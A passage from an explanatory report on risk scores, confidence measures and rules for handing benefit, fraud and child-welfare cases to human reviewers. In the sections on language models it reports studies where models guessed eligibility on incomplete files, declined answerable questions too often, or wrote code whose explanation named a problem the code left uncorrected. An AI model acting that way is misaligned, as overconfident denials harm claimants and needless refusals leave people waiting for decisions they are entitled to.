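Both corrections assume that closed and investigated referrals with the same records had the same underlying risk. This is doubtful at a hotline, because staff hear the allegation and many models don't use it. If staff tend to close the more reassuring calls, even 40 percent is too low for the calls they don't close. The corrections also need some closed referrals of each kind. If a county has always investigated a certain kind of referral, its records can't show what happens without an investigation, which is a good reason for the tool to withhold a score meant to predict that.

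Selective labels make the usual signs of uncertainty less reliable, as well as the scores. Ten models trained on the 100 referrals would all give about 16 percent, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. A calibration check against the same records would show good results, and a conformal list would have the same error.

A withholding rule can make the problem worse over time. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts at online merchants review the purchases the model is least confident about, not a random sample. If a benefits office sent only its doubtful claims to investigators, it would likewise collect outcomes for those claims but for almost none of the claims the model had confidently cleared, so the model's confident mistakes would be missing from the data.

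Random checks can fill part of this gap. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how federal and state teams in the United States already review a random sample of unemployment insurance decisions every quarter. An office could use results like these to test scores on claims that no model had selected.

An agency that asks a language model to write its scoring software should check for itself whether the code corrects for past decisions. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a modeling task and examined the code they wrote. When the request contained no hint, none of the child welfare code from the six earlier models made this correction, compared with 23 percent of the code from the five newer models. In 57 percent of the newer models' child welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code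 didn't correct it. When the request set out the target, the assumption and the procedure, nearly all the code was right.

### Language models that read the file

Language models are also starting to read case files. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that a Michigan official told state senators in March 2026 that the health and human services department had begun using an AI case reader for food assistance. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and flags discrepancies before benefits are paid, but staff still decide every case. In Los Angeles, caseworkers tried a chatbot that answers questions about benefit rules. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that their accuracy rose by an average of 40 percent, but that figure does not measure whether the chatbot declined to answer when it should have.

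When a file lacks a necessary fact, the most useful output names that fact. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, give the example of a worker in Colorado who quit after her employer cut her pay from $35 to $25 an hour. She may qualify for unemployment benefits if the cut was unreasonable and she objected to it. If nothing in the file shows whether she objected, the output "The file does not show whether she objected to the cut" is more useful than "60 percent likely to be eligible" because it shows the official what to ask her. One phone call can settle the question, whereas guessing risks a wrongful denial or an overpayment.

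A new federal law makes states pay part of the cost of food assistance based on their payment error rates, and Michigan Advance notes that wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as an error in that rate. A tool that rejected every applicant with a missing pay stub could therefore make Michigan's error rate look better.

### Measuring a language model's confidence

Developers can read the probability that a model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. They can also ask the model to rate its answer from 0 to 100, or show it the answer and read the probability it gives to "true". Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups the repeated answers by meaning before computing their entropy, so "she qualifies" and "the claimant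 is eligible" count as one answer. If seven answers out of ten mean "eligible" and three mean "ineligible", the entropy is 0.88 bits.

None of these measures is dependable alone. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 difficult science questions with one small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement between repeated answers correlated most strongly with correctness, but the correlation was only 0.31. The model also got nearly all of 50 competition mathematics problems wrong. The researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three of those problems, and it averaged 92 percent. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the measures can rank differently depending on how researchers compare them, even on identical answers.

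Token probabilities work better for the narrower task of copying what is on a page. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), a page passed to lighter review only if the model gave every field on it a confidence of at least 0.99. Of the 2,702 pages that passed, 19 were wrong. A lower limit of 0.965 had reached 99 percent accuracy on an earlier batch but reached only 98.7 percent on the test pages. For the owners' details, which were harder to read, fewer than 1 percent of pages passed the 0.99 limit, so staff had to review nearly everything.

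A document can contain an error even when confidence is high for every field. If a form has 20 fields, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole form is right only about 82 percent of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends checking calibration for the unit that someone will make a decision about, which in a benefits office is usually the claim.

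Even a well-calibrated reading of one pay stub doesn't reveal that another is missing. Comparing repeated answers can also fail to reveal missing information. If a model assumes each time that the worker objected to her pay cut, its answers will all agree and their semantic entropy will be zero.

### Tests with a fact missing

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language models decline to decide when a real benefit file is incomplete. The closest is a Colorado study by Afane and colleagues, who worked with the state's labor department and had access to its training materials. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance and omitted one to four necessary facts from 56 percent of them. They gave four AI systems the same laws and official guidance and asked for a clear determination.

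The systems were right 84 to 90 percent of the time when they had complete facts, but when facts were missing, they recognized the gap in only 8 to 30 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, though none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Asking for a clear determination may have encouraged this, so the researchers also tried telling the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing.

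| System | Right on complete cases | Recognized incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary request | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to look for gaps | 90% | 44% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary request | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, told to look for gaps | 68% | 90% |
| Checklist method (SPEC) | 89% | 89% |

The instruction stopped most of GPT 5.2's guessing, but the model also withheld recommendations on many claims it could have decided. A claimant with a complete file would wait for an official to ask for information already in the file.

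The checklist method, SPEC, first lists what the law and the guidance require, then looks for each item in the file. A separate step reviews the result and decides whether any gap could change the outcome, and only then can the system make a determination. When the researchers merged this review into the previous step, the share of incomplete cases that the system recognized fell from 89 to 70 percent. Keeping the review separate seems to help considerably in recognizing incomplete cases, although it also makes the system slower and more expensive to run.

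Much newer models do better at this when the answer format lets them decline. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked 12 models about changes in satellite images and accepted "insufficient evidence" as an answer to every question. Ten of the models chose it in at least 30 of the 36 attempts where it was the right answer. Some models declined too often. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 questions of another type on all three attempts, though Claude Opus 5.5 answered 15 of them correctly every time. Satellite images are very different from pay stubs, but the same trade-off appeared in Colorado.

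An agency can't assume that a newer or larger model will be better at acknowledging what it doesn't know. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including some about items added after the models' documents ended. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often it acknowledged the gap. Giving the models relevant documents helped nearly all of them, but letting them search again usually made them worse. Some models answered that the new item did not exist. A benefits chatbot with last year's manual could make the same mistake about a new allowance.

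Partial information seems especially risky. *CLADE* (2026) gave small models a page that either lacked the answer altogether or contained a related but less specific fact. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, declined to answer 84 percent of the time with the first kind of page but only 55 percent with the second. Quarterly wages are a less specific fact when the law depends on weekly ones, so a file like those in Michigan may lead a model to guess more often than an empty one would. Small models matter in practice. Magesh and colleagues used one of similar size in Colorado because the claims data had to stay on the agency's own secure system.

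Their trial did use real files, from 200 past claims by workers who had quit, but it tested a different skill. The model drafted follow-up questions, and eight officials decided whether to send any. The officials asked for more facts in 87 percent of claims, with or without the model's help. The sample was not representative of all claims, so that rate may not hold elsewhere, though it suggests that incomplete files are common in contested cases. The model's help did not measurably improve the questions or save time overall.

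The same kind of records could support the missing test. Colorado has kept the questions its officials asked on past claims and the replies. Researchers could give a model each file as it stood before the replies arrived and see whether it declines to decide and lists the facts the official went on to request. Officials sometimes ask needless questions or overlook important ones, so experienced reviewers would have to check a sample of the files before anyone used the officials' questions as an answer key.

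## Setting the threshold and staffing the cases handed over

After an agency has set aside the scores it cannot trust, it must still decide which of the remaining cases the tool should settle and which a person should. The standard rule weighs the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking someone. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits that paper with the model of a classifier that may decline to answer based on this trade-off.

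### A rule from three costs

Suppose a benefits office can do three things with a claim. It can pay it, stop the payment, or hand the claim to a member of staff. Stopping an honest claim costs a, and paying a fraudulent one costs b. Handing a claim over costs d, mostly staff time and the claimant's wait. If the chance of fraud is p, the expected costs are:

- paying: p × b
- stopping the payment: (1 − p) × a
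- handing over: d

The office should pay, stop the payment or hand the case over, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Paying costs no more than handing over when p × b is at most d, so the office pays if p is at most d/b. Stopping the payment costs no more than handing over when (1 − p) × a is at most d, so the office stops it if p is at least 1 − d/a. It hands over every case in between.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so a, the cost of stopping an honest claim, can be set to 1. If paying a fraudulent claim is four times as bad, b is 4. If a review costs 0.4, the lower threshold is 0.4/4 = 0.10 and the upper one is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.60. For a claim with a 30 percent chance of fraud, the average cost is 1.2 for paying, 0.7 for stopping and 0.4 for handing over, so the claim goes to a person.

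If a review costs 0.8 instead, both thresholds are 0.20 and there is no band between them. At exactly 20 percent all three actions cost 0.8, and at any other score either paying or stopping costs less than a review. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the general condition that a band exists only if d is less than ab/(a + b). An office whose reviews are too slow and expensive to meet this condition should hand over no cases, however doubtful the claim. A manager who finds this unacceptable has probably set a too low. If stopping an honest person's payment is as bad as missing a fraud, so that a is also 4, the band runs from 20 to 80 percent.

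Chow's original version treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, so the band is symmetrical around 50 percent. Kaiser and colleagues tried a rule of this form on German job seekers, passing everyone between 30 and 70 percent to a caseworker. It implies that overlooking someone who will be out of work for a year is exactly as bad as wrongly predicting this for someone else, and that a caseworker's review is 30 percent as bad as either mistake.

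An outsider can do the same calculation for any pair of thresholds, because b/a equals (1 − upper threshold) divided by the lower threshold. An office that pays when the estimated probability of fraud is below 5 percent and stops payments when it is above 50 percent is treating a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a wrongly stopped payment, whether or not anyone there agreed to that.

Working backwards like this is useful because d is hard to set directly. Hu remarks that the costs of errors may be known from the setting where the tool is used, but that the costs of rejecting a case are generally unknown. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes setting two limits on how often the tool may reject cases, then searching for thresholds that stay within them. A manager may find it easier to set a limit than to choose d, though the limit still implies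 a value for d.

The rule also depends on p being accurate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The claim based on another worker's wages has a score of 95 percent, so the office would stop the payment without a review. The office therefore has to check the records before it applies the thresholds.

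But the estimates need not be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. An office with thresholds of 10 and 60 percent would stop the payment whether the estimate was 70 or 90 percent, so it should focus its calibration checks on claims with estimates near 10 and 60 percent.

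### Coverage and selective error

In this invented example, an office has 1,000 claims in a week and a tool that gives well-calibrated fraud scores. The tool scores 600 claims at 2 percent, 100 at 6 percent, 100 at 15 percent, 110 at 30 percent, 40 at 50 percent and 50 at 80 percent. In total, 126 of the claims are fraudulent. The costs are the same as before (a = 1, b = 4, d = 0.4). If the tool does not hand a claim over, it pays or stops it, whichever has the lower expected cost.

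| Scores handed over | Claims handed over | Coverage | Selective error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 14.0% | 239 |
| 30% | 110 | 89% | 7.1% | 206 |
| 15% to 50% | 250 | 75% | 3.7% | 182 |
| 6% to 80% | 400 | 60% | 2.0% | 208 |

Researchers often plot selective error against coverage as a curve. In this example, selective error falls with each reduction in coverage, but the total cost is lowest at 250 hand-overs and then rises. A manager who looked only at the curve would have no reason to stop at 250, because the curve leaves out the cost of the reviews.

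Selective error also leaves out how well staff decide. The 250 claims they review include 68 of the week's 126 fraudulent ones, so the measure misses more than half of the fraud. Selective error is 3.7 percent whether staff get 10 percent or 40 percent of those claims wrong, but the office's mistakes for the week rise from 53 to 128, only 12 fewer than the 140 it would make with no reviews.

### When the person who decides also makes mistakes

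Using a fixed cost d assumes that a hand-over is equally worthwhile for every kind of claim and whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected to this assumption in *Predict Responsibly*, using the example of a model that detects skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence passes those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing these melanomas, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

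The remedy is to replace d with the expected cost of the person's own decision:

d = r + (1 − p) × f × a + p × m × b

Here r is the cost of the reviewer's time and the claimant's wait, f is the chance that the reviewer stops an honest claim, and m is the chance that the reviewer pays a fraudulent one.

Suppose two claims both have a 30 percent chance of fraud and r is 0.2. The first claimant has three part-time jobs. Staff can phone the employers, and they get only 10 percent of such claims wrong. Handing this claim over has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.39, which is less than the 0.7 from stopping the payment. The second claim rests on foreign documents that nobody in the office can read, and staff get 40 percent of such claims wrong. Handing it over has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.96, which is more than 0.7, so under the rule the tool would stop the payment. A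 sensible manager would hire a translator, but the formula covers only the options the office already has.

The rule treats the two claims differently even though they have the same score, so no pair of thresholds on the score could produce this result. The tool also has to estimate how often staff are right about each kind of case.

Learning to defer is a way to train a tool to do this. The developer takes past cases for which the agency has the facts on file, the true outcome and the decision a person made, and uses them to train two functions. One predicts the outcome, and the other decides whether to use that prediction or hand the case to a person. Training adjusts both functions to make a total penalty as small as possible. Each case the tool keeps adds a penalty for any mistake the tool makes, and each case it hands over adds a penalty for any mistake the person makes, plus a fixed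 penalty for the review if the developer wants one. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person's expected penalty is the same for every case, this procedure reduces to the older rule with a fixed d.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best possible rule for the simplest version of the problem, in which all mistakes are equally serious and reviews are free. The tool should hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the model's answer is 70 percent likely to be right and staff are right about such claims 75 percent of the time, the claim goes to staff. If those figures are 95 percent for the model and 90 percent for staff, the claim stays with the model.

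Their training method adds "hand over" to the possible answers "fraudulent" and "honest". For each past claim, training raises the score of the true answer. If the staff member judged the claim correctly, it raises the score of "hand over" too. The finished tool gives the answer with the highest score. A developer can add this to an existing neural network with one extra output and a different training formula.

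Training the two functions together lets a simple model focus on the cases staff find difficult. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of people, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups may fit neither, but if it leaves the first group to the expert, it can fit the second well.

Madras and colleagues ran their main experiments on records of U.S. defendants. One model predicted who would reoffend, and a second model, given extra information, stood in for the human decision-maker. In one test the researchers reversed 30 percent of the simulated person's decisions about younger defendants, making the simulated person less accurate overall than the predicting model. The tool that had learned to defer handed over more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. It was more accurate than a tool with a fixed d at every rate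 of handing over, and at its best it was more accurate than either the model or the simulated person alone.

This shows that the method can find a weakness when one exists, but the test made this easy. The extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offense, which revealed the answer for those defendants. The weakness also depended on a single characteristic, age. A real caseworker's mistakes may depend on the time of day, the quality of the interview or a colleague's advice, none of which is in the file.

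### The records that learning to defer needs

The method needs human decisions on its training cases, and a fraud office has few such decisions because its staff see only a small share of claims. For a benefits office, getting staff decisions on 10,000 ordinary claims, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's time. Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions could come from many people, because their mistakes tend to follow common patterns, but the total work would be the same.

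Developers can instead train a model to imitate staff and use it to fill in the missing decisions. Leitão and colleagues warn that this fails when staff have seen only a selection of cases, since their decisions on doubtful claims may be a poor guide to how they would decide easy ones. A tool already in use is hard to retrain for the same reason, because staff no longer decide the claims it handles itself.

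A hotline has more records of human decisions, because a team decides every referral. But these records have the problem of selective labels. If the county already uses a tool, the teams also saw its scores when they decided, so the records no longer show how they would decide without it.

Another drawback of training the two functions together is that the training does not reward accuracy on the cases the model hands over. Leitão and colleagues note that the model's output is therefore useless as advice on those cases, and that the agency has nothing to fall back on if reviewers are unavailable. If half the fraud team is off sick, for example, some claims will have neither a reviewer nor a meaningful score. An agency that expects gaps in staffing should train the model on all cases first and choose the hand-over rule afterwards.

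### When the caseworker decides anyway

Because a hotline team decides every referral anyway, the relevant comparison is between caseworkers' decisions with and without the score, on the same kind of referral. Comparing the model's accuracy with the caseworker's doesn't show whether the score improves those decisions.

Suppose that teams make the right decision on families with long local records 70 percent of the time without a score and 75 percent with one. For families who have just moved to the county, they are right 68 percent of the time without a score and 64 percent with one. The county should show the score for the first group and withhold it for the second. This comparison does not use the model's accuracy. A score that is less accurate than the team may still help if it prompts someone to open an old file. Teams may also make worse decisions with a more accurate score if they overrule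 it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

An agency can measure the effect of a withholding rule at its threshold if it knows the true outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2024) describes two ways to do this. If the agency has the model's predictions for the cases handed over to people, it can compare them with what people decided. If it has only the human decision on one side of the threshold and only the model's on the other, it can compare the error rates just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity.

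A county can adapt the second approach to an advisory tool. If it hides scores whenever its measure of doubt exceeds 0.70, it can compare referrals at 0.69 with those at 0.71. If the teams' error rate jumps from 25 to 30 percent at the threshold, withholding the score made decisions worse there. The result applies only near the threshold, so it would not justify showing scores that are far more doubtful. The comparison is valid only if families just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, and if hiding the score on one case does not affect how staff handle another. A backlog would violate the second condition, because each additional review delays the others.

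### Why a hand-over costs more in fraud screening

Hiding a score at a hotline adds almost no work, so the cost r is close to zero and the county can base its choice only on the quality of the decisions. If the county instead defers doubtful referrals to a senior supervisor, it also has to account for the supervisor's limited hours, because the supervisor would not otherwise have read those referrals.

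In fraud screening, nobody would otherwise have looked at most of the claims, so every hand-over is new work. If a review takes half an hour, the 250 hand-overs in the invented week take 125 hours, which is more than three full-time jobs. An office that now examines 5 percent of its claims reviews 50 a week, so it would have to do five times as many reviews.

Handing a case to a reviewer can also leave an honest claimant waiting for rent money. The office can reduce this harm by paying first and reviewing afterwards. But it may then struggle to recover what it paid on fraudulent claims, and a claimant who made an innocent mistake could end up in debt.

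### More hand-overs than staff can review

Suppose the office adopts the band from 10 to 60 percent, which sends 250 claims a week to staff who can review only 150. The backlog grows by 100 claims a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 claims are waiting, and anyone whose claim is added to the queue waits almost seven weeks for a decision.

The hand-over cost then includes a seven-week wait, so it is no longer 0.4, and the thresholds calculated from 0.4 are wrong. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media platforms, where people review posts that an algorithm passes to them. Standard learning to defer assumes a fixed cost and an immediate answer from the reviewer. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the delay depends on which posts the algorithm sends for review and in what order.

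The simplest remedy is to raise d in the formula until the band contains only as many claims as staff can handle. With d at 0.6, the thresholds move to 15 and 40 percent. The 110 claims at 30 percent all go to staff. The 100 claims at 15 percent are exactly on the lower threshold, and the office can choose 40 of them at random to fill the remaining places. The week's total loss, including staff time, is 198 units, where one unit is the harm of stopping one honest claim. It would be 182 if staff could review all 250 claims, so hiring people for the other 100 reviews would save 16 units a week after paying for their time.

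The 40 claims at 50 percent look the most doubtful, but they are the first to lose their review. Stopping them causes an average loss of only 0.5 each, so a review saves less there than at 15 or 30 percent. However, 20 of those 40 people are honest, and they would lose their payments without anyone reading their files. If the office finds that unacceptable, it has again set the value of *a* too low.

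The order changes if the tool may not stop payments on its own, a restriction that European law will often impose. The office can then only pay a claim or hand it over, and a review is worth more the higher the chance of fraud. With 150 places, it should take the claims at 80 and 50 percent first, and then 60 of those at 30 percent. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement that is common in financial fraud detection, in which staff review the highest-scoring cases and the system accepts the rest automatically. An office that does this is handing over the cases most likely to be fraud, even if it describes its policy as handing over the uncertain ones.

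Limits also have to apply to the right period. *FiFAR* sets a separate limit for each analyst in each batch of cases, because balancing the workload over a month is different from balancing it daily, and it allows for absent analysts. An office that can review 150 claims a week will still build up a backlog if its rule hands over 150 in an average week, since a week with 180 leaves claims unreviewed, while the spare hours in a week with 120 are partly lost. The office should plan for fewer hand-overs than its staff could handle in theory, and decide beforehand what happens to a claim that nobody reaches in time.

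### Choosing who gets which case

An office with several reviewers can also decide which of them gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to decide a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of mistakes, with a limit on each analyst's caseload so that the best analyst doesn't get every case.

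The system needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, a record an office already has for the cases its staff review. The two models are trained separately, so the fraud model can still be used when analysts are away.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial applications for bank accounts, generated from real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. They varied how much a missed fraud counted relative to a wrongly rejected application, and how many cases were flagged for review, which gave six scenarios. In one of the middle scenarios, a missed fraud counted about 17 times as much. The mistakes per 100 flagged cases were then equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds when the fraud model decided every case, 4.0 when cases were assigned at random to the analysts and the model, 3.63 with an earlier method of learning to defer, and 3.40 with DeCCaF.

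DeCCaF did significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six scenarios, and the average reduction in cost was 8.4 percent. In the sixth, the comparison was inconclusive, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. That scenario had the highest cost of missed fraud relative to wrongful rejection, and the estimates of which analyst would be right were worse than guessing.

The gains are modest, and the analysts were simulated. The researchers generated each analyst's errors from a formula based on the features of the application and the model's score, so the errors followed a pattern that a model could learn. The nine analysts and the fraud model each received about a tenth of the cases, so the experiment tested who should review a case but not how many cases an office should hand over.

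Alves and colleagues point out that if the solver gives the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that person's error rate will rise and may look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases from time to time, which would allow a fair comparison between analysts and provide fresh data for retraining.

### More reviewers or a better model

An office with too few reviewers can hire more or spend the money on a model that leaves fewer claims in doubt. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared these two investments for German job seekers, using records of about 554,000 spells of unemployment. They tried to find the 15 percent of people who would be out of work longest. Their model explained 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of predictions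 about people's lives.

If caseworkers examined the 10 percent of job seekers with the longest predicted unemployment, they would reach 28 percent of the target group. Examining 25 percent of job seekers would reach 56 percent of the group, and reaching three quarters would require examining roughly 40 percent.

The researchers then compared examining another 10 percent of job seekers with using a model that explained another 10 percentage points of the variation. Over much of the range they studied, the extra examinations found more people in the target group. Their theory suggests that small improvements in prediction matter most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything, and few agencies have a model like that. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1 to 8 percent fewer people in the target group than the full model.

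This supports hiring reviewers, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count no harm when a caseworker examines someone outside the target group. That assumption is reasonable if the caseworker is offering help with finding a job, but a fraud office cannot make it. Of every 40 people examined to reach three quarters of the group, about 29 would not belong to it, and in a fraud office those 29 would be honest claimants under suspicion.

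The choice also depends on what the agency is trying to achieve. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia. The best plan for reaching as many households below the poverty line as possible expanded the program and data collection together. When the researchers gave more weight to the poorest households, most of an initial budget went to data collection.

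The same work found that, for the German job seekers, most of the benefit of prediction came from data on their past dealings with the employment agency. Further kinds of data added little. A benefits office that already uses its own records may likewise gain more from another reviewer than from another database, provided that it takes into account the honest people who will have to answer that reviewer's questions.

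## What caseworkers decide with a risk score and without one

Whether a hotline should show a score depends on whether its teams decide better with the score than without it. Researchers have studied this in a few American counties. Two Colorado counties hid scores from some teams at random, a third county's software could display scores only in the morning, and a fault in Allegheny County's system showed hotline staff wrong scores. None of these studies examines decisions where an agency hid the score because the model's prediction was uncertain, so they provide only indirect evidence about withholding.

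### A trial with hidden scores

From November 2020 to March 2022, one of Colorado's largest counties randomly chose which families' risk scores its screening teams could see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. The county assigned whole households, and a family that was referred again during the trial stayed in the same group.

A team of about five people listened to the allegation, and then one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the referral in the tool. For some families, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child. If there was no score, the note-taker typically wrote "No Score". The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do. They were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases in which they could have seen it. The model was the same kind that Haim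 and Vaithianathan studied, so it did not use the new allegation.

Grimon and Mills tracked harm to the children using statewide hospital records, which the teams could not see. They combined six kinds of visit that may point to abuse or neglect, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that ordinary care would have prevented, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see scores, which is about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who didn't. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17.

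The county investigated about 30 percent of the children's referrals whether or not teams had access to risk scores, but the teams with scores seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. Among children whose referrals were closed, later harm was lower if the team had scores. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had scores, compared with 6 percent when it didn't.

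This is the best evidence available on the subject, but it is not overwhelming. If scores made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the index about 5 percent of the time, and in injuries about 7 percent of the time. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in removals or in new referrals of the same children. The trial is also part of a research program led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose center developed the tool.

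### Hard for the team or hard for the model

Nearly all the benefit came from difficult referrals. Grimon and Mills used three separate signs of difficulty and found the same pattern with each. The changes below are in standard deviations of the harm index, so a negative number means less harm.

| Sign of a difficult referral | Share of children | Change with scores, these children | Change with scores, all others |
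|---|---|---|---|
| Notes contain a question mark or a word such as "unclear" | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Team talked for 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Child had a relevant hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

A county that withheld the score whenever its team was unsure would have lost almost all of the trial's gains, which counts against hiding scores on hard cases.

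However, the three signs measure how hard a referral was for the team, while a withholding rule normally depends on how hard it is for the model. A family with 25 earlier referrals has more history than anyone can read in a quarter of an hour, but a model can process it at once and was probably trained on many similar families. The model has almost no data on a family that arrived from another state in the spring, yet the team may find the referral easy if a doctor has reported a broken arm.

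The risk is greatest when a referral is hard for both the team and the model, such as a vague report about a family with no local file. The team would welcome help, but the score it gets is low because records are missing. The trial can't show whether scores helped or hurt in such cases, because about 71 percent of the children had a family history with the agency, so the model probably had records for most of the referrals the teams found hard. A county could find out by estimating how uncertain the score is for each referral, for example by measuring how much several models disagree, and then hiding scores at random where uncertainty is high.

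The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, whether or not they had the tool, partly because many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation. But the score changed what they discussed. When teams had a score, they more often mentioned the other children in the home, and who had custody of them, in their notes. They also used more words about timing, such as "prior" and "new", for all but the lowest-scoring children. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed.

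The trial doesn't rule out the possibility that any number would have had this effect by drawing attention to the family's history. If so, a county could withhold a doubtful score and still display a short summary of the family's records. This remains a guess because no group in the trial received only a summary.

Hiding high scores seems to do the most harm. When teams closed the referral of a child who scored 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if the team had no access to the score, but only 0.1 above average if it did. The difference is imprecise because there were few such children. Even so, a county that wants to withhold very high scores should have good evidence that they are wrong.

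Teams in this trial knew that the missing scores had been removed at random. An outage during the trial is slightly closer to the case where a tool withholds a score because of uncertainty. For 11 percent of the children in the group with scores, the team looked for a score but couldn't see one because the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as the group without scores, but there were only about 250 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Teams may also respond differently to an outage than to a score withheld because of uncertainty.

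### Scores in the morning only

In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams began to see scores in December 2021, but only in morning sessions because of a technical limit in the case management system. This must be a different county from the one in the trial, where teams were already using scores in 2020 and fewer than 4 percent of the children were Black, compared with 17 percent in Haim and Vaithianathan's county. But the two tools are closely related and Vaithianathan was involved in both, so the studies are not fully independent.

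The data contain about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child on one referral. The main estimates use far fewer records. The estimate for consulting the score uses 6,845, and the estimate for having it available uses about 22,800. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced. But Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge later in the paper that they couldn't use such a design, because the timestamps were too unreliable to show which of the earlier referrals had come up in the morning.

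Without that baseline, the comparison is much weaker. After the tool arrived, morning teams sent 48 percent of their cases for investigation and afternoon teams sent 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. This difference can't be attributed to the tool, because the morning and afternoon referrals came from somewhat different kinds of reporter and contained different allegations, and the two sessions may already have differed before the tool arrived.

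After adjusting for the differences they could observe, Haim and Vaithianathan found that the investigation rate for low-risk referrals was about 9 percentage points lower among teams that consulted the score. Among teams that only had access to it, the rate was about 4 points lower for low-risk referrals and about 5 points higher for high-risk ones. The abstract, however, reports no effect on higher-risk referrals. The safest conclusion is that seeing a low score made teams slightly more willing to close a referral.

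Even this effect faded after the early months, although staff consulted the scores more often over time. Teams may have learned to predict the score, or they may have kept opening the tool without letting it influence them. Haim and Vaithianathan also say the model may have become less accurate. In such a county, hiding some scores would probably change few decisions. Managers would learn more by finding out why staff had stopped responding to the scores.

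The way the screen displayed scores also affected decisions. Each score had a category and a color, and referrals just above the line between orange and red were more likely to be investigated than very similar ones just below it. Haim and Vaithianathan found no such increase at the other lines. A doubtful score that falls just inside the red zone may therefore influence the decision more than it should.

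### What teams said in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, also gave risk scores to randomly chosen teams, and it let researchers record the teams' meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams with access to scores.

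The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in between. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. One team looked up the score after a long discussion of a complicated referral, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. The screen also showed how often children with each score had later gone into foster care, but nobody discussed those percentages. Fewer than 5 percent of children with scores below 9 had gone into foster care, compared with 35 percent of those who scored 20, so a score near the middle of the scale meant a fairly small chance of it.

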